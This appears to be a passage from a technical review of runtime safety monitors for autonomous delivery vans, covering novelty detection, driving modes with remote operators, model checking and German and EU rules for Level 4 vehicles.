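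One remedy is the group's existing LiDAR detector, which needs no training data and no agreement about classes. If it ran alongside the perception validator, it could stop the vehicle for a solid object that both models had missed. The 2026 paper mentions that the safe zone was previously used to detect obstacles, but it uses the zone only to select which objects to compare. Another candidate is the rule-based perception method that the 2026 design keeps as a backup. As a third voter, it would make different mistakes from the networks, although it would still depend on the same LiDAR as one of them.

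In 2022, Bansal and colleagues took this approach further with an architecture called Synergistic Redundancy, which Aniculaesei and colleagues describe in their review of related work. The architecture separates the driving software from a safety layer that runs in parallel. The safety layer's algorithms can offer deterministic guarantees because their task is much narrower. Bansal and colleagues demonstrated the architecture for obstacle detection and collision avoidance, the same task that PLUTO's monitor has.

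Sensors outside the vehicle can reveal some errors that all on-board sensors share. Castelino and colleagues describe a check against outside data in *Connected Vehicle Perception Monitoring*. They relate it to UL 4600, a standard for safety arguments about autonomous vehicles, which recommends monitoring for operational faults and violations of design assumptions.

The van's sensors cannot detect a pedestrian hidden behind a parked lorry, however many models process their data, but a camera across the street may have a clear view of her. The camera's data only helps if its positions and times are aligned with the van's. At 5 m/s, the van travels 1 metre while a message is delayed by 0.2 seconds. A mismatch could then come from the delay or from an error in the roadside camera, so the monitor would need loose thresholds and would miss smaller errors in the van's own perception.

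## Recognising situations that were never tested

The situation monitor has to detect unfamiliar objects and scenes, because comparing perception models does not reveal an object that all of them miss.

### A list or a measure of similarity

Mauritz's version lists each tested situation in a canonical form, so that the same situation is always recorded the same way. For example, the software might always list the surrounding cars clockwise from the front, regardless of the order in which the sensors detected them. On the road, the monitor puts the current situation into this form and looks it up in the list. If there is no entry, an engineer can later see which quantity had no match.

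This doesn't work for raw camera images, because a camera practically never records exactly the same image twice, so every image would cause an alarm. Rausch and colleagues therefore replace the lookup with a degree of similarity. The monitor accepts the current image x if the training data contain an image y for which

similarity(x, y) ≥ θ,

where θ is a threshold. Researchers call this novelty detection, anomaly detection or out-of-distribution detection, with slightly different meanings. The "distribution" is the statistical pattern of the training data.

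A learned measure of similarity has one major advantage over the list, which is that it uses the image itself, so it could flag a lorry that the perception software has left out of the object list. But it may also wrongly accept something new because it resembles something old, whereas the list treats everything without an entry as new.

### Compress, rebuild, compare

The group's usual tool for measuring similarity is the autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its input. An encoder compresses an image into a small set of numbers, and a decoder rebuilds the image from them. There are too few numbers to store each pixel separately, so the network has to use regularities in its training images. A network trained on handwritten digits should therefore rebuild a new 7 well but a photograph of a face badly.

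For an image with n pixels x₁ to xₙ and a rebuilt version with pixels x̂₁ to x̂ₙ, the rebuilding error is

e(x) = (1/n) Σ (xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)².

The monitor raises an alarm when e(x) exceeds a threshold. Rausch and colleagues trace this principle to Japkowicz and colleagues. They also mention a later project by Amini and colleagues, in which an autoencoder trained on daytime driving flagged images taken at night.

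The threshold, following Richter and Roy, is the 99th percentile of the errors on the training images, so 1% of those images (300 out of 30,000) lie above it. If familiar images on the road produce similar errors, 1% of them will also cause false alarms. A camera that supplies 10 images per second would then cause one false alarm every ten seconds on average. The alarms would probably come in bursts, since successive images are similar. The true rate may be higher, because the network tends to reconstruct new images slightly less well than those it was trained on.

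Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more novel images through. A higher threshold also takes more data to estimate. Limiting false alarms to one in ten hours would require the 99.9997th percentile, and 30,000 images are too few to estimate it. Alternatively, the monitor can average the error over several images, as does SelfOracle, an autoencoder-based monitor described in *EvoEye* (2026). Averaging delays the alarm, and a van at 5 m/s travels 2.5 metres in half a second.

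### Seven known digits and three unknown ones

Richter and Roy trained an autoencoder on handwritten digits, and it recognised letters as novel. Rausch and colleagues repeated this with 100 digits and 100 letters and got no errors. They suspected the task was too easy, because the letters were in unusual fonts and looked very different from the digits. A car has to detect whether an image calls for a different action, which may have little to do with how different the image looks.

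Pixel differences are a poor guide to how much two situations differ, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a pedestrian steps into a grey-scale image of 1280 by 720 pixels, covering an area of 20 by 50 pixels and changing each by 100 grey levels. This adds about 11 to the mean squared difference. A cloud that darkens the whole image by four grey levels adds 16, although the car has to brake only for the pedestrian. The group's two similar zebra-crossing images pose the same problem, because only one requires the car to stop.

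To test this, Rausch and colleagues trained each network on 30,000 images of the digits 0, 1, 4, 6, 7, 8 and 9, leaving out 2, 3 and 5. Each method then had to sort 100 images of known digits, 100 of the three unknown digits, and 100 of nine letters (A to J without E). As a benchmark, they used an ordinary classifier for the seven digits and counted an image as novel if no digit reached a probability of 99%.

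| Method | False alarms on known digits | Unknown digits missed | Letters missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 3% | 14% | 69% |
| Plain autoencoder | 0% | 83% | 0% |
| Autoencoder with seven neurons in the middle | 2% | 57% | 0% |
| Semi-semantic autoencoder | 8% | 8% | 0% |
| Fully semantic version | 20% | 0% | 0% |

The plain autoencoder compresses the 784 pixels of an image to 50 numbers. Those numbers are apparently enough to describe pen strokes in general, so the autoencoder can also rebuild a 3, even though it was never trained on one.

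The semi-semantic version still measures the error in pixels, but the number of known classes determines the shape of the network. If there are n classes, the number of neurons f in the middle layer has to satisfy

⌈log₂ n⌉ ≤ f ≤ n.

For seven digits, this rule allows between three and seven neurons. Three are enough to number the digits in binary, and seven give each digit its own. Two further rules set the number of layers and make them narrow quickly towards the middle. Applying only the first rule reduced the misses from 83% to 57%. The best network, with hidden layers of 512, 128, 7, 128 and 512 neurons, missed 8%. Rausch and colleagues found this network by experiment, and the only novel images they list are the 200 in the final evaluation. If they also used those images to choose the network, the 8% is too low.

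The fully semantic version uses the same autoencoder but compares labels instead of pixels. The classifier labels both the original image and the rebuilt one, and the monitor raises an alarm if the labels differ. For instance, a rebuilt 3 might look like an 8, which would trigger the alarm even if few pixels had changed. This is much closer to what a car needs, and the monitor caught all 200 novel images.

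It also flagged a fifth of the known digits. Rausch and colleagues reply that false alarms are less critical for safety than misses, which is true of any single image. But at 10 images per second, a 20% rate means two false alarms every second, and a van that braked for each of them would be unusable. The false alarms also make it hard to say how much better the later versions are. The false-alarm rate rose from 0% to 20% as the misses fell, and a plain autoencoder with a lower threshold would also have missed fewer digits. The results don't include a comparison at equal false-alarm rates.

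A perfect score on 100 unknown digits does not mean that the method never misses one. A method that misses 3% of them would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 100 right, by the formula used for failure-free test miles. A colleague reproduced the experiments, so a procedural mistake is less likely, but the dataset is very simple, with each image showing a single character in 28 by 28 grey pixels. Rausch and colleagues treat the work as an early result that they still had to validate on real traffic.

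### From digits to street scenes

Two years later, the group tried street scenes. In *Towards exploring adversarial learning for anomaly detection in complex driving scenes*, Habib, Cho and colleagues (2023) used GANomaly, a type of generative adversarial network. One network rebuilds images while a second learns to tell the rebuilt images from real ones, which pushes the first to produce more realistic results. GANomaly then compresses the original and rebuilt images into codes and uses the distance between the codes as its anomaly score. An unfamiliar object should be missing from the rebuilt image, so the codes should differ.

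After reproducing GANomaly's published results on handwritten digits, Habib and colleagues applied it to Berkeley DeepDrive, a collection of photographs taken from cars in varied weather and light. The images are labelled with 19 classes, and the researchers treated four as novel: riders, bicycles, motorcycles and trains. They trained the network on 6,239 images containing none of these four classes, then tested it on another 902 without them and 957 with at least one.

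They calculated the score in two ways, and neither worked. One flagged 3 of the 957 novel images and 16 of the 902 normal ones, so it flagged normal images more often than novel ones. The other flagged 509 novel images and 442 normal ones, about half of each group, which is little better than chance. The researchers had even used 98 of the novel test images to help choose the threshold.

GANomaly failed because it reconstructed the novel objects too well. In one example, it reconstructed a motorcycle in the corner of the image without visible distortion. Most of the novel objects also took up few pixels, and some of the labels were misleading. One image was labelled "train" although no train was visible, and in another the train looked much like a building.

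Habib and colleagues also report an accuracy of 96.3%, but they calculated it after rescaling the scores of normal and novel images separately, using the lowest and highest score in each group. Suppose the normal scores run from 2 to 10 and the novel scores from 0 to 7. A score of 5 then becomes 0.38 if the image is normal and 0.71 if it is novel, so a threshold between the two sorts the images correctly even though the network gave them the same score. This rescaling requires knowing in advance which images are novel. Habib and colleagues acknowledge that using the novel images in this way defeats the purpose of anomaly detection, and they conclude that the method failed on driving scenes.

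*Comparing autoencoder-based approaches for anomaly detection in highway driving scenario images* reported somewhat better results on simulated motorway scenes. Autoencoders detected novel content in some cases, but their performance varied between experiments, and the paper concludes that more research is needed before anyone relies on them in cars.

### Why a network can rebuild what it has never seen

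The motorcycle result is an example of a more general problem. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, show that a low rebuilding error does not prove that the input is familiar. They prove this for linear autoencoders, the simplest kind, and the main idea of the proof can be illustrated with two numbers instead of an image. Suppose that in every training example the two numbers are equal and lie between 0 and 1. A linear autoencoder can compress each pair to a single number and rebuild it perfectly. It will also rebuild the pair (1000, 1000) perfectly, although this is far from anything in the training data. The pair (0.6, 0.4) is much closer to the training data, but it comes back as (0.5, 0.5) and so has a larger error.

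Bouman and Heskes found the same weakness in a nonlinear image network trained on the digits 4, 5 and 7. They constructed an image that resembled none of the three but had a rebuilding error of only 0.014. The lowest error on any training image was 8.47, so by this measure the meaningless image was more familiar than every real digit. The network's middle layer had two neurons, which the Clausthal group's first rule allows for three classes, so a narrow middle layer does not guarantee a high error on unfamiliar images. The fully semantic check would probably not help either, because a classifier will almost always give the same label to an image and a near-perfect copy.

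Bouman and Heskes had to search for these images, and some training runs did not have the problem. Ordinary traffic may rarely produce such images. Vehicle makers should still worry, because an autoencoder can appear to work well, and they cannot tell from familiar data alone whether it will fail on future input.

### The person lying on the road

In the 2026 trial with the Volkswagen ID.3, Aslam and colleagues tested the situation monitor using only the front colour camera. A person lay on the ground in the car park, in the car's path. The training data included pedestrians but none lying down. The monitor flagged the person as an anomaly, which triggered an emergency stop and a recording of the scene. The researchers then retrained the perception model with the recording and repeated the test. This time the model recognised the person as a pedestrian, and the monitor raised no alarm.

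The first run is encouraging because the monitor flagged a person on the ground, a rare case of the sort developers forget, without anyone having described it beforehand. But the run covered a single scene, which the researchers assessed qualitatively. They name autoencoders and GANomaly as methods for the monitor but give no error rates, so the trial doesn't show whether the group has overcome the problems of 2023 or how often the monitor would stop the car for something harmless.

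The second run is harder to interpret. The alarm stopped because the scene had become familiar, as expected after training on a recording of nearly the same scene, but this does not show that the car now responds correctly. In the group's 2021 design, engineers first retrain the perception software with the new images and then retrain the autoencoder so that it accepts them as known. The second step will silence the alarm even if the first has gone wrong. If somebody had labelled the person as a tarpaulin, the autoencoder would learn to rebuild the scene just as well, and the car would lose the alarm that had stopped it.

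In this trial, perception recognised the person, so the first step seems to have worked, but the car also has to brake. Aslam and colleagues report no emergency stop in the second run, but they don't say whether the driving software would have stopped the car by itself. The planner might, for instance, predict that a pedestrian will walk out of the way, which someone lying on the ground may be unable to do.

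Repeating the second run with other people, clothing, postures and light would give better evidence, provided engineers check each time that the person is on the object list and that the car stops. In Mauritz's development cycle, a situation enters the record only after an accepted test, and retraining needs a similar condition. Engineers should also check that the monitor still flags other unfamiliar things on the ground, such as an injured deer, because retraining can make it accept more than they intended. Simulation could supply many of the variations. *EvoEye*, which also refines a monitor with newly recorded scenarios, varies 20 parameters in a simulated motorway scene, including the other vehicles' speeds and braking.

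### What newer detectors can do

Other researchers have achieved much better results than the group did in its 2023 experiment. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) reviews methods that mark the pixels of unknown obstacles on the road, such as lost cargo, and compares them on two sets of test images. SegmentMeIfYouCan includes snow and night scenes, while Lost and Found closely matches the usual training data in camera, light and location. The table gives the share of ordinary pixels that each method wrongly flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the obstacle pixels.

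| Method | SegmentMeIfYouCan | Lost and Found |
|---|---|---|
| RbA (flags pixels that fit no known class) | 0.08% | 22.57% |
| UEM (a separate module for unknown objects) | 0.10% | 1.45% |
| LR (uses a large pretrained segmentation model) | 0.20% | 100% |
| PixOOD (trained without examples of unknown objects) | 0.30% | 4.46% |
| Classifier's own confidence | 16.60% | 33.20% |

The best methods make very few errors on SegmentMeIfYouCan, but a manufacturer who tested only on that set would learn little about how they perform on Lost and Found. RbA has the lowest error rate on SegmentMeIfYouCan but flags more than a fifth of the ordinary pixels on Lost and Found, even though those images are closer to its training data. LR reaches 95% detection on Lost and Found only by flagging every pixel.

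Shoeb and colleagues add that a vehicle needs a fixed threshold, while the benchmarks mostly use measures that don't require one. For some methods, a small change in the threshold makes a large difference, and there are seldom enough labelled unknown objects to set it properly. Several of the best methods are also too large to run in real time on a car's computer. Many train on stand-ins for unknown objects, cut out of other image collections. This helps considerably, but it is unclear how well a network trained this way detects objects that resemble none of the stand-ins.

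The results in the last row are poor because classifiers are often confident about kinds of input that were absent from their training data. The 2021 digit classifier, for example, assigned 69% of the letters to some digit with a probability of at least 99%. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that there is no easy fix. A classifier trained to separate cars from trucks learns only the features that distinguish them. If a dog shares some of those features with trucks, the classifier may confidently label it a truck. Its confidence reflects how much better the object fits one known class than another, not whether it belongs to any of them.

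A classifier's internal features, like its confidence, can fail to reveal that an input is of a kind it was never trained on. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used its features to detect dogs. The detector scored 0.537, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, because the training hadn't required the network to learn how dogs differ from cats.

One response is to take the features from a network trained on a much larger and more varied collection of images. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) do this in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*. They work out how the features of the car's training images are distributed and treat an image as unfamiliar if its features fall in a sparsely populated region. The simplest version makes a single comparison, between the current image and the average of the training images.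 They report that the approach outperformed existing detectors and that perception improved on the images that remained after they removed the flagged ones.

This answers part of the objection, since such a model has probably learned to tell dogs from cats. But it must still combine thousands of differences with no information about which will matter. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, the features that worked best for detecting one kind of unfamiliar image made detection worse for others. Keser and colleagues use a few unfamiliar images to set their threshold, so even their method needs some advance information about what unfamiliar images will look like.

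Most of these detectors check one image at a time and can miss an unusual sequence of ordinary scenes. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) instead monitors how road users move over time. It compares detectors at equal false-alarm rates, which the 2021 experiment did not do, and measures how long each takes to detect a change. Its unfamiliar scenes are real recordings with slightly altered movements, so they only approximate a snow-covered road or an emergency vehicle cutting in.

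Even a perfect novelty detector would miss some dangers, because a car can make a bad decision in a familiar place. In a test of 15 unsafe driving plans in *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), SelfOracle flagged one or two, depending on the type of autoencoder, and a rule-based monitor flagged four. The sample is small, but SelfOracle's low score is unsurprising, because a rebuilding error measures how unusual the input is and doesn't depend on where the car plans to go.

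## What the vehicle does after an alarm

In the group's trials with moving vehicles, each reported alarm led to an emergency stop. The reacting component, which the group calls "mode control", and a human operator in a remote control centre then choose among five driving modes.

### Five driving modes

Mode control receives the results of the obstacle detector and the camera check, the vehicle's speed and steering angle, and the operator's requests. It uses them to select a mode, which it passes to the driving software. Aniculaesei and colleagues described the modes in 2023:

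| Mode | What happens | Who can select it | Who is responsible for the driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully autonomous | The vehicle drives itself without restrictions, with the larger safe zone | Operator | Driving system |
| Limited autonomous | The vehicle drives itself more slowly, with a smaller safe zone | Operator | Driving system and operator together |
| Remote manual | The operator drives from the control centre | Operator | Operator |
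| In-place manual | A person in the vehicle drives | Operator | The person driving |
| Emergency stop | The vehicle brakes to a halt and stays there | The cage or the operator | Operator |

The vehicle can switch to emergency stop on its own, but only a human can end the stop, even if the obstacle has gone. The operator can also switch the cage off, in which case a violated requirement no longer stops the vehicle.

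The group calls this stepwise loss of independence "graceful degradation". The term is also common in work on car computers, where it usually means shutting down less important programs so that critical ones can use their hardware. *Reliability Analysis of Gracefully Degrading Automotive Systems* (2023) describes how this makes the critical programs more reliable and the others less so. The Clausthal design instead reduces the vehicle's speed and independence.

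Responsibility passes to the operator at the emergency stop. But a van braking from 20 km/h at 5 m/s² stops in about 1.1 seconds, probably before the operator has looked at the screen, so the operator can hardly be held responsible for where it stopped, though they can reasonably be held responsible for what it does next.

The control centre's display shows whether the camera image is valid, whether anything is in the safe zone, the current driving mode, and whether the delivery is active, blocked or complete. The operator also sees live camera pictures, the LiDAR points around the vehicle and a map. One centre can supervise several vehicles. In 2025, Aniculaesei and colleagues proposed that for larger fleets, centres divide the road network between them, much as control towers divide airspace, and hand vehicles over at the boundaries.

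### A delivery round with three alarms

The group developed these modes in VanAssist, a project that ran from October 2018 to June 2021 and included the parcel company DPD. TU Braunschweig's *VanAssist*, a short project description, gives the federal funding as €2.70 million. The van was supposed to drive itself to the next meeting point while the postman delivered parcels on foot. To test this, the group devised a delivery round in which the van drops the postman at a pedestrian zone and drives around it to meet him.

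On the way to the first meeting point, an obstacle such as a rubbish bin narrows the road. The obstacle enters the safe zone, so the van stops and alerts the operator. The operator looks at the live pictures and selects limited autonomous driving, and the van drives slowly through the gap. It then requests a return to full autonomy, which the operator has to confirm.

Next, children playing with a ball run into the street, and the van stops again. This time the operator waits until they leave, then returns the van directly to full autonomy. The cage raises the same alarm for the bin and for the children, so the operator has to decide whether to drive past or wait.

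The last alarm comes while the van is parked at the second meeting point. Leaves cover the front camera, so the camera check fails. Because the van is stationary, the emergency stop only prevents it from setting off. The operator can't remove the leaves remotely, so they ask the postman to do it. Once the postman reports back and the camera picture is clear, the operator restores full autonomy.

The group demonstrated the complete sequence in the laboratory with a 1:8 scale model car. On the test track in Braunschweig, it tested only parts of the sequence with the full-size van PLUTO: stopping for a static obstacle, detecting a covered camera, and operating the van from the control centre. Neither account of the track tests describes a test in which a person ran in front of the van.

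The later LogiSmile project demonstrated the narrow-road scenario separately, at full size, in Hamburg in 2022. *Runtime Safety Assurance of Autonomous Vehicles used for Last-mile Delivery in Urban Environments* (Aslam, Aniculaesei et al., 2023) reports that PLUTO stopped 1 metre from a car parked close to its route. The operator switched PLUTO to limited mode, and it drove past. PLUTO had stopped because the car was in its safe zone. The paper instead attributes the stop to the situation being new and potentially not considered during development, but this cage had no situation monitor, so it could not have recognised the situation as new.

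The Hamburg demonstration took place in an enclosed part of a parking area. The control centre was in a room on the same site, and two Wi-Fi routers connected it to the van. The trial shows that an operator can take over and resolve a simple blockage, but provides little evidence about supervising a van across a city over a mobile network.

### What model checking can prove

The group built mode control as a state machine, which is a set of modes and the conditions for moving between them. The state machine is deterministic, so the same mode and inputs always lead to the same next mode. The group built it in Ansys SCADE, a development tool for safety-critical software. SCADE's code generator translates the state machine one-to-one into C++, so properties that engineers prove for the state machine should also hold for the program.

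Engineers can therefore examine the state machine with a model checker, a program that searches all the states the machine can reach for one that violates a specified property. If the program finds one, it returns the sequence of steps that led there. If it completes the search without finding any, the property holds for every possible sequence of inputs, which test driving cannot establish.

For example, let m(k) be the driving mode at step k. To prove that the van never sets off again by itself, engineers could check that

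m(k) = emergency stop and no operator request ⇒ m(k+1) = emergency stop.

To prove that mode control always acts on an alarm during autonomous driving, they could check that

cage on, m(k) = fully autonomous and safe zone occupied ⇒ m(k+1) = emergency stop.

Aniculaesei and colleagues (2025) list no properties of this kind. They explain that SCADE's model checker can verify the state machine against the safety requirements, and say this shows that the system is always in one of four states: full autonomous driving, limited autonomous driving, remote manual driving or emergency stop. They give neither formulas nor the results of a verification run.

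Being in one of four states is a very weak property. Any state machine with only those four states has it, even one that can switch from emergency stop to full autonomy without anyone's approval. The published verification claim doesn't establish the stronger properties, though the group's state machine may well have them, since according to the 2023 paper the van never makes that switch by itself.

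Aniculaesei and colleagues go further and say that verification ensures the vehicle stays in a safe state while responsibility passes between the system and the operator. Their claim assumes negligible delays between the vehicle and the control centre, and between the sensors and the rest of the driving system. This is a strong assumption for a van that sends live video over a mobile network.

Even without delays, a proof about mode control doesn't show that the inputs to mode control are correct. "Safe zone occupied" is either true or false in the state machine, so the proof would still hold if the LiDAR detector had missed a pedestrian. The proof also doesn't show that the safe zone is long enough, that the brakes work or that the operator chooses the right mode.

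Another gap is that the group doesn't list the state of the radio link among the inputs to mode control. Unless another component checks the link, mode control can't distinguish a broken connection from an operator who has made no request. This is harmless if the van is stationary, but a van in full autonomy would keep driving with nobody able to stop it remotely.

### Falling back to simpler perception

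The 2026 design by Aslam and colleagues adds two reactions that change how the vehicle perceives its surroundings and could make some emergency stops unnecessary.

When perception models disagree, the voter can exclude the inconsistent one. When the situation monitor raises an alarm, all the learned models are suspect, so the vehicle switches to geometric detection, the rule-based LiDAR method, which classifies a rectangle of a suitable size as a vehicle and a cylinder as a pedestrian. The vehicle can continue under restrictions or, as a last resort, come to a controlled stop.

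Geometric detection should work well for some unfamiliar scenes. Aslam and colleagues give the example of a cyclist doing a wheelie, which could confuse a network trained on ordinary cyclists. The bicycle still reflects laser light, and the vehicle needs to avoid it whatever its rider is doing.

The person lying on the ground in the group's own trial is a harder case. That person isn't shaped like an upright cylinder or a car, so rules with fixed size limits might leave them unclassified or filter out their points as part of the road. The fallback could then be less reliable than the learned model in the kind of scene that triggers the fallback. A cautious version would treat any solid group of points in the vehicle's path as an obstacle, even if it fits none of the shapes.

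Aslam and colleagues say they had not yet validated the automatic switch to geometric detection. In their tests of both monitors, the car stopped instead of switching. They also leave to future work the rules for voting and switching and how the two monitors should work together. Those rules will have to deal with false alarms, because if the situation monitor raised one every few seconds, the vehicle would keep switching between two perception methods and might lose track of moving objects each time.

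### When stopping is dangerous

An emergency stop protects whatever is in front of the vehicle, but can endanger the people behind it. Suppose an autonomous car brakes from 100 km/h at 8 m/s² and stops after 48 metres. A coach behind it at the same speed, whose driver reacts after one second and brakes at 5 m/s², needs 105 metres. The coach will hit the car unless it was at least 57 metres behind, so a false alarm from the cage can cause an accident.

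The designers acknowledge that the emergency stop is only a fail-safe reaction, and they plan fail-operational ones. In their 2025 proposal, a van that meets a static obstacle would request limited mode without stopping first and steer around the obstacle. The operator would watch and could still trigger an emergency stop.

An operator would need an earlier warning to approve a switch to limited mode. The safe zone is only slightly longer than the vehicle's stopping distance, so once an obstacle has entered it, there is little time to do anything except brake. With the illustrative values used for the safe zone, a van at 5 m/s reaches the obstacle 1.2 seconds after the alarm if it doesn't slow down. An operator can't assess the scene and approve a different mode in that time. To use limited mode, the vehicle must either detect the obstacle much farther away or be allowed to switch without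 approval.

Aniculaesei and colleagues also describe a motorway example in which a car with its hazard lights on partly blocks the lane and the operator temporarily reduces the autonomous vehicle's speed. At 100 km/h, the vehicle travels 278 metres in ten seconds, so the operator needs to know about the obstruction well in advance. In the example, the operator therefore receives data from any roadside sensors as well as from the vehicle.

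### Getting past by shrinking the safe zone

Limited mode gets the van past an obstacle partly by relaxing the rule that stopped it, using a smaller safe zone. Much of this reduction is justified because a slower van needs less distance to stop. In the earlier example, a van at 5 m/s had a safe zone of 6 metres, including a margin of 1 metre. At 2 m/s, the van needs only 1.4 metres to react and stop. If limited mode also removes the margin, the zone shrinks by 4.6 metres, of which 3.6 metres come from the lower speed.

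That calculation concerns the distance ahead, but on a narrow road the problem is often the space at the side, which slowing down does not increase. If the margin also extends sideways, removing it lets the van pass closer to a parked car than the original requirement allowed. A low speed makes a scrape less serious, but someone could still open a car door into the van's path.

The designers reply that the operator shares responsibility in limited mode and watches the van continuously. Aniculaesei and colleagues concede that the operator's manual reconfiguration limits the safety the system can assure in this scenario. The operator is also slower than the cage. Suppose the video arrives after 0.2 seconds, the operator reacts in 1 second and the stop command takes 0.1 seconds. At 2 m/s, the van travels 2.6 metres before it begins to brake and another 0.4 metres while braking. The operator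 therefore can't prevent a collision with anything that appears less than 3 metres ahead, whereas the cage needs only 1.4 metres. The operator is more useful for noticing dangers early, such as a person sitting in the parked car who may be about to get out.

### One operator, many vehicles

Remote operators have limited attention. In their LogiSmile paper, Aslam and colleagues noted of another system that human experts may not consistently pay attention to every detail. In their own design, the on-board cage monitors each vehicle and alerts the operator when something is wrong. The area covered by a control centre can also be divided among several operators.

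Whether this is enough depends on the number of alarms. If an operator supervises N vehicles, each vehicle raises λ alarms per hour and each alarm takes τ hours to resolve, the operator is busy for a share of the time equal to

ρ = N · λ · τ.

With 20 vans, one alarm per van every two hours and three minutes per alarm, the operator is busy half the time (ρ = 0.5). If alarms occur independently and at random, about half of them will come while the operator is dealing with another van. Limited mode takes up especially much of the operator's time because the operator has to watch the van until it passes the obstacle. A situation monitor with frequent false alarms would quickly make the workload unmanageable.

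A single event can also trigger alarms in many vehicles at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the street and obstructed traffic. Waymo later said that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote employee. It said the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests came at once that some cars had to wait for an answer, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service and later announced a software update to help its cars handle such outages more decisively.

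Those cars did not have a dependability cage, but a fleet with one could have the same problem. At dusk, every van in a city could fail its camera check within a few minutes and then wait for an operator. The group tested one vehicle at a time and didn't report operators' response times, so its trials can't show how many vehicles one person could supervise. Waymo's solution was to let its cars make more decisions themselves, which reduces operators' workload but also removes a human check in unusual conditions.

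### German and European rules

Germany has allowed Level 4 vehicles on public roads since 2021, in operating areas approved by the authorities. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), summarises the requirements. Each vehicle needs a "technical supervisor" (Technische Aufsicht), a person who can deactivate it remotely and approve manoeuvres it proposes. The vehicle must check any manoeuvre the supervisor specifies and must not carry it out if it would endanger people.

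German law requires that an autonomous vehicle in normal operation be able to drive in its approved area without constant monitoring. Aniculaesei and colleagues overstate this requirement when they write that the supervisor must monitor the vehicle continuously. For vehicles on test, however, the regulation that sets out the details, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022) of the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr, requires permanent monitoring by a supervisor on site. A prototype like PLUTO therefore could not rely on a remote operator alone during tests on public roads.

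When a Level 4 vehicle reaches its limits or develops a fault that affects autonomous driving, it must enter a "minimal-risk state". The law defines this as a standstill in the safest possible place, with the hazard lights on and due regard for traffic. The cage's emergency stop instead brakes immediately, wherever the vehicle is. Immediate braking may be the only way to avoid a collision, but if a leaf on the lens caused the alarm, the van would usually have time to pull over. The vehicle must also enter the minimal-risk state if its radio link fails, which the published description of mode control does not cover. VanAssist ended in June 2021, before the detailed regulation existed, so these requirements would apply only to a future version.

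After the stop, the regulation requires the supervisor to investigate what caused it and whether it was necessary before allowing the vehicle to continue, and to document the result. If a defect in the vehicle caused the stop, the supervisor must drive it manually until the defect is permanently repaired. If the stationary vehicle endangers traffic, it must be removed from the road immediately, and the investigation follows later using stored data.

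Under these rules, the van can probably return to autonomous driving after the postman removes a leaf, but a loose lens requires manual driving until it is repaired. The supervisor can't tell from the camera check which of the two caused the alarm.

Supervisors need a suitable driving licence, training from the manufacturer, and a degree or technician's qualification in a field such as mechanical or electrical engineering. They may delegate work to people with at least three years' experience in transport or the vehicle trade, who must train every year and pass a practical test with simulated malfunctions. These requirements make it expensive to add operators when a fleet raises too many alarms.

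A separate regulation from 2025 allows remote driving, in which a person controls the vehicle from elsewhere. The cage's remote manual mode is closer to remote driving than to technical supervision, so a company that wanted to use all five modes would have to consider both sets of rules.

Legal liability also differs from the responsibilities assigned to the driving modes. The keeper, such as the delivery company, is liable for damage from the vehicle's operation regardless of fault. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the technical supervisor is liable only for a negligent or intentional breach of duty. An operator would therefore not be liable for a collision just because the van had switched to emergency stop.

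When Germany passed its laws in 2017 and 2021, neither the EU nor the UN had rules on the use of autonomous vehicles. Since 2022, an EU regulation has allowed approval of fully automated driving systems that operate in a defined area, on a fixed route or in a car park. EU-wide approval is limited to small series of up to 1,500 vehicles a year. If a vehicle can also be driven manually from a driver's seat, it may switch between manual and fully automated driving only while stationary. A cage would have to enforce this condition whenever it left in-place manual mode. Engineers could verify the condition by model checking if the state machine took the vehicle's speed as an input.

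The German regulation also requires an extended check before each day's driving and a full inspection every 90 days. *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), a position paper from the digital industry association Bitkom, calls the fixed 90-day interval disproportionate because autonomous vehicles continuously diagnose themselves. That argument is reasonable for faults that the vehicle can detect, but an inspection with calibrated equipment could also find a sensor that drifts too slowly for either of the cage's monitors to raise an alarm.

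## Monitoring for security and privacy

None of the group's published trials involved an attacker or tested a privacy rule. In 2018, Aniculaesei and colleagues named safety, security and privacy as their goals, but the monitors in the group's papers from 2021 to 2026 check safety requirements. Aslam and colleagues took the thresholds of their 2026 function monitor from a hazard analysis, which deals with accidents rather than attacks. The "adversarial learning" that Habib and colleagues describe trains two networks against each other and involves no attacker.

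Nobody appears to have published a dependability cage for security or privacy. The closest work is UNCOVER, a German research project on monitoring autonomous vehicles in operation. According to Insinuator's *BMBF UNCOVER*, the project addressed ISO 21448 together with ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles. ERNW Research, one of the partners, advised on data collection and assessed the security of the monitoring platform itself.

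The group's funding and its interest in perception may explain much of this gap. But there is also a technical obstacle, because a monitor cannot check some security and privacy rules by observing one vehicle on one trip.

### What a monitor can learn from one run

Computer scientists call the record of a single run a trace. Some rules forbid a "bad thing" that happens at a definite moment in a trace, and they call such a rule a safety property, whether or not anyone could get hurt. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, follow a definition by Alpern and Schneider, in which the bad thing must be observable in finite time and impossible to undo. If S is the set of allowed traces, S is a safety property when

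t ∉ S ⇒ t has a finite beginning m, and no trace that begins with m is in S.

Many security rules are safety properties. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* gives the example of a rule that a program must not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor for this rule needs only two states. It starts in "no file read", moves to "file read" when the program first reads a file, and from then on blocks all sending. A similar monitor could stop a delivery van from sending data to outsiders once its software has read a stored street recording. Access rules are also safety properties, for instance the rule that only the control centre in charge of a van may change its driving mode.

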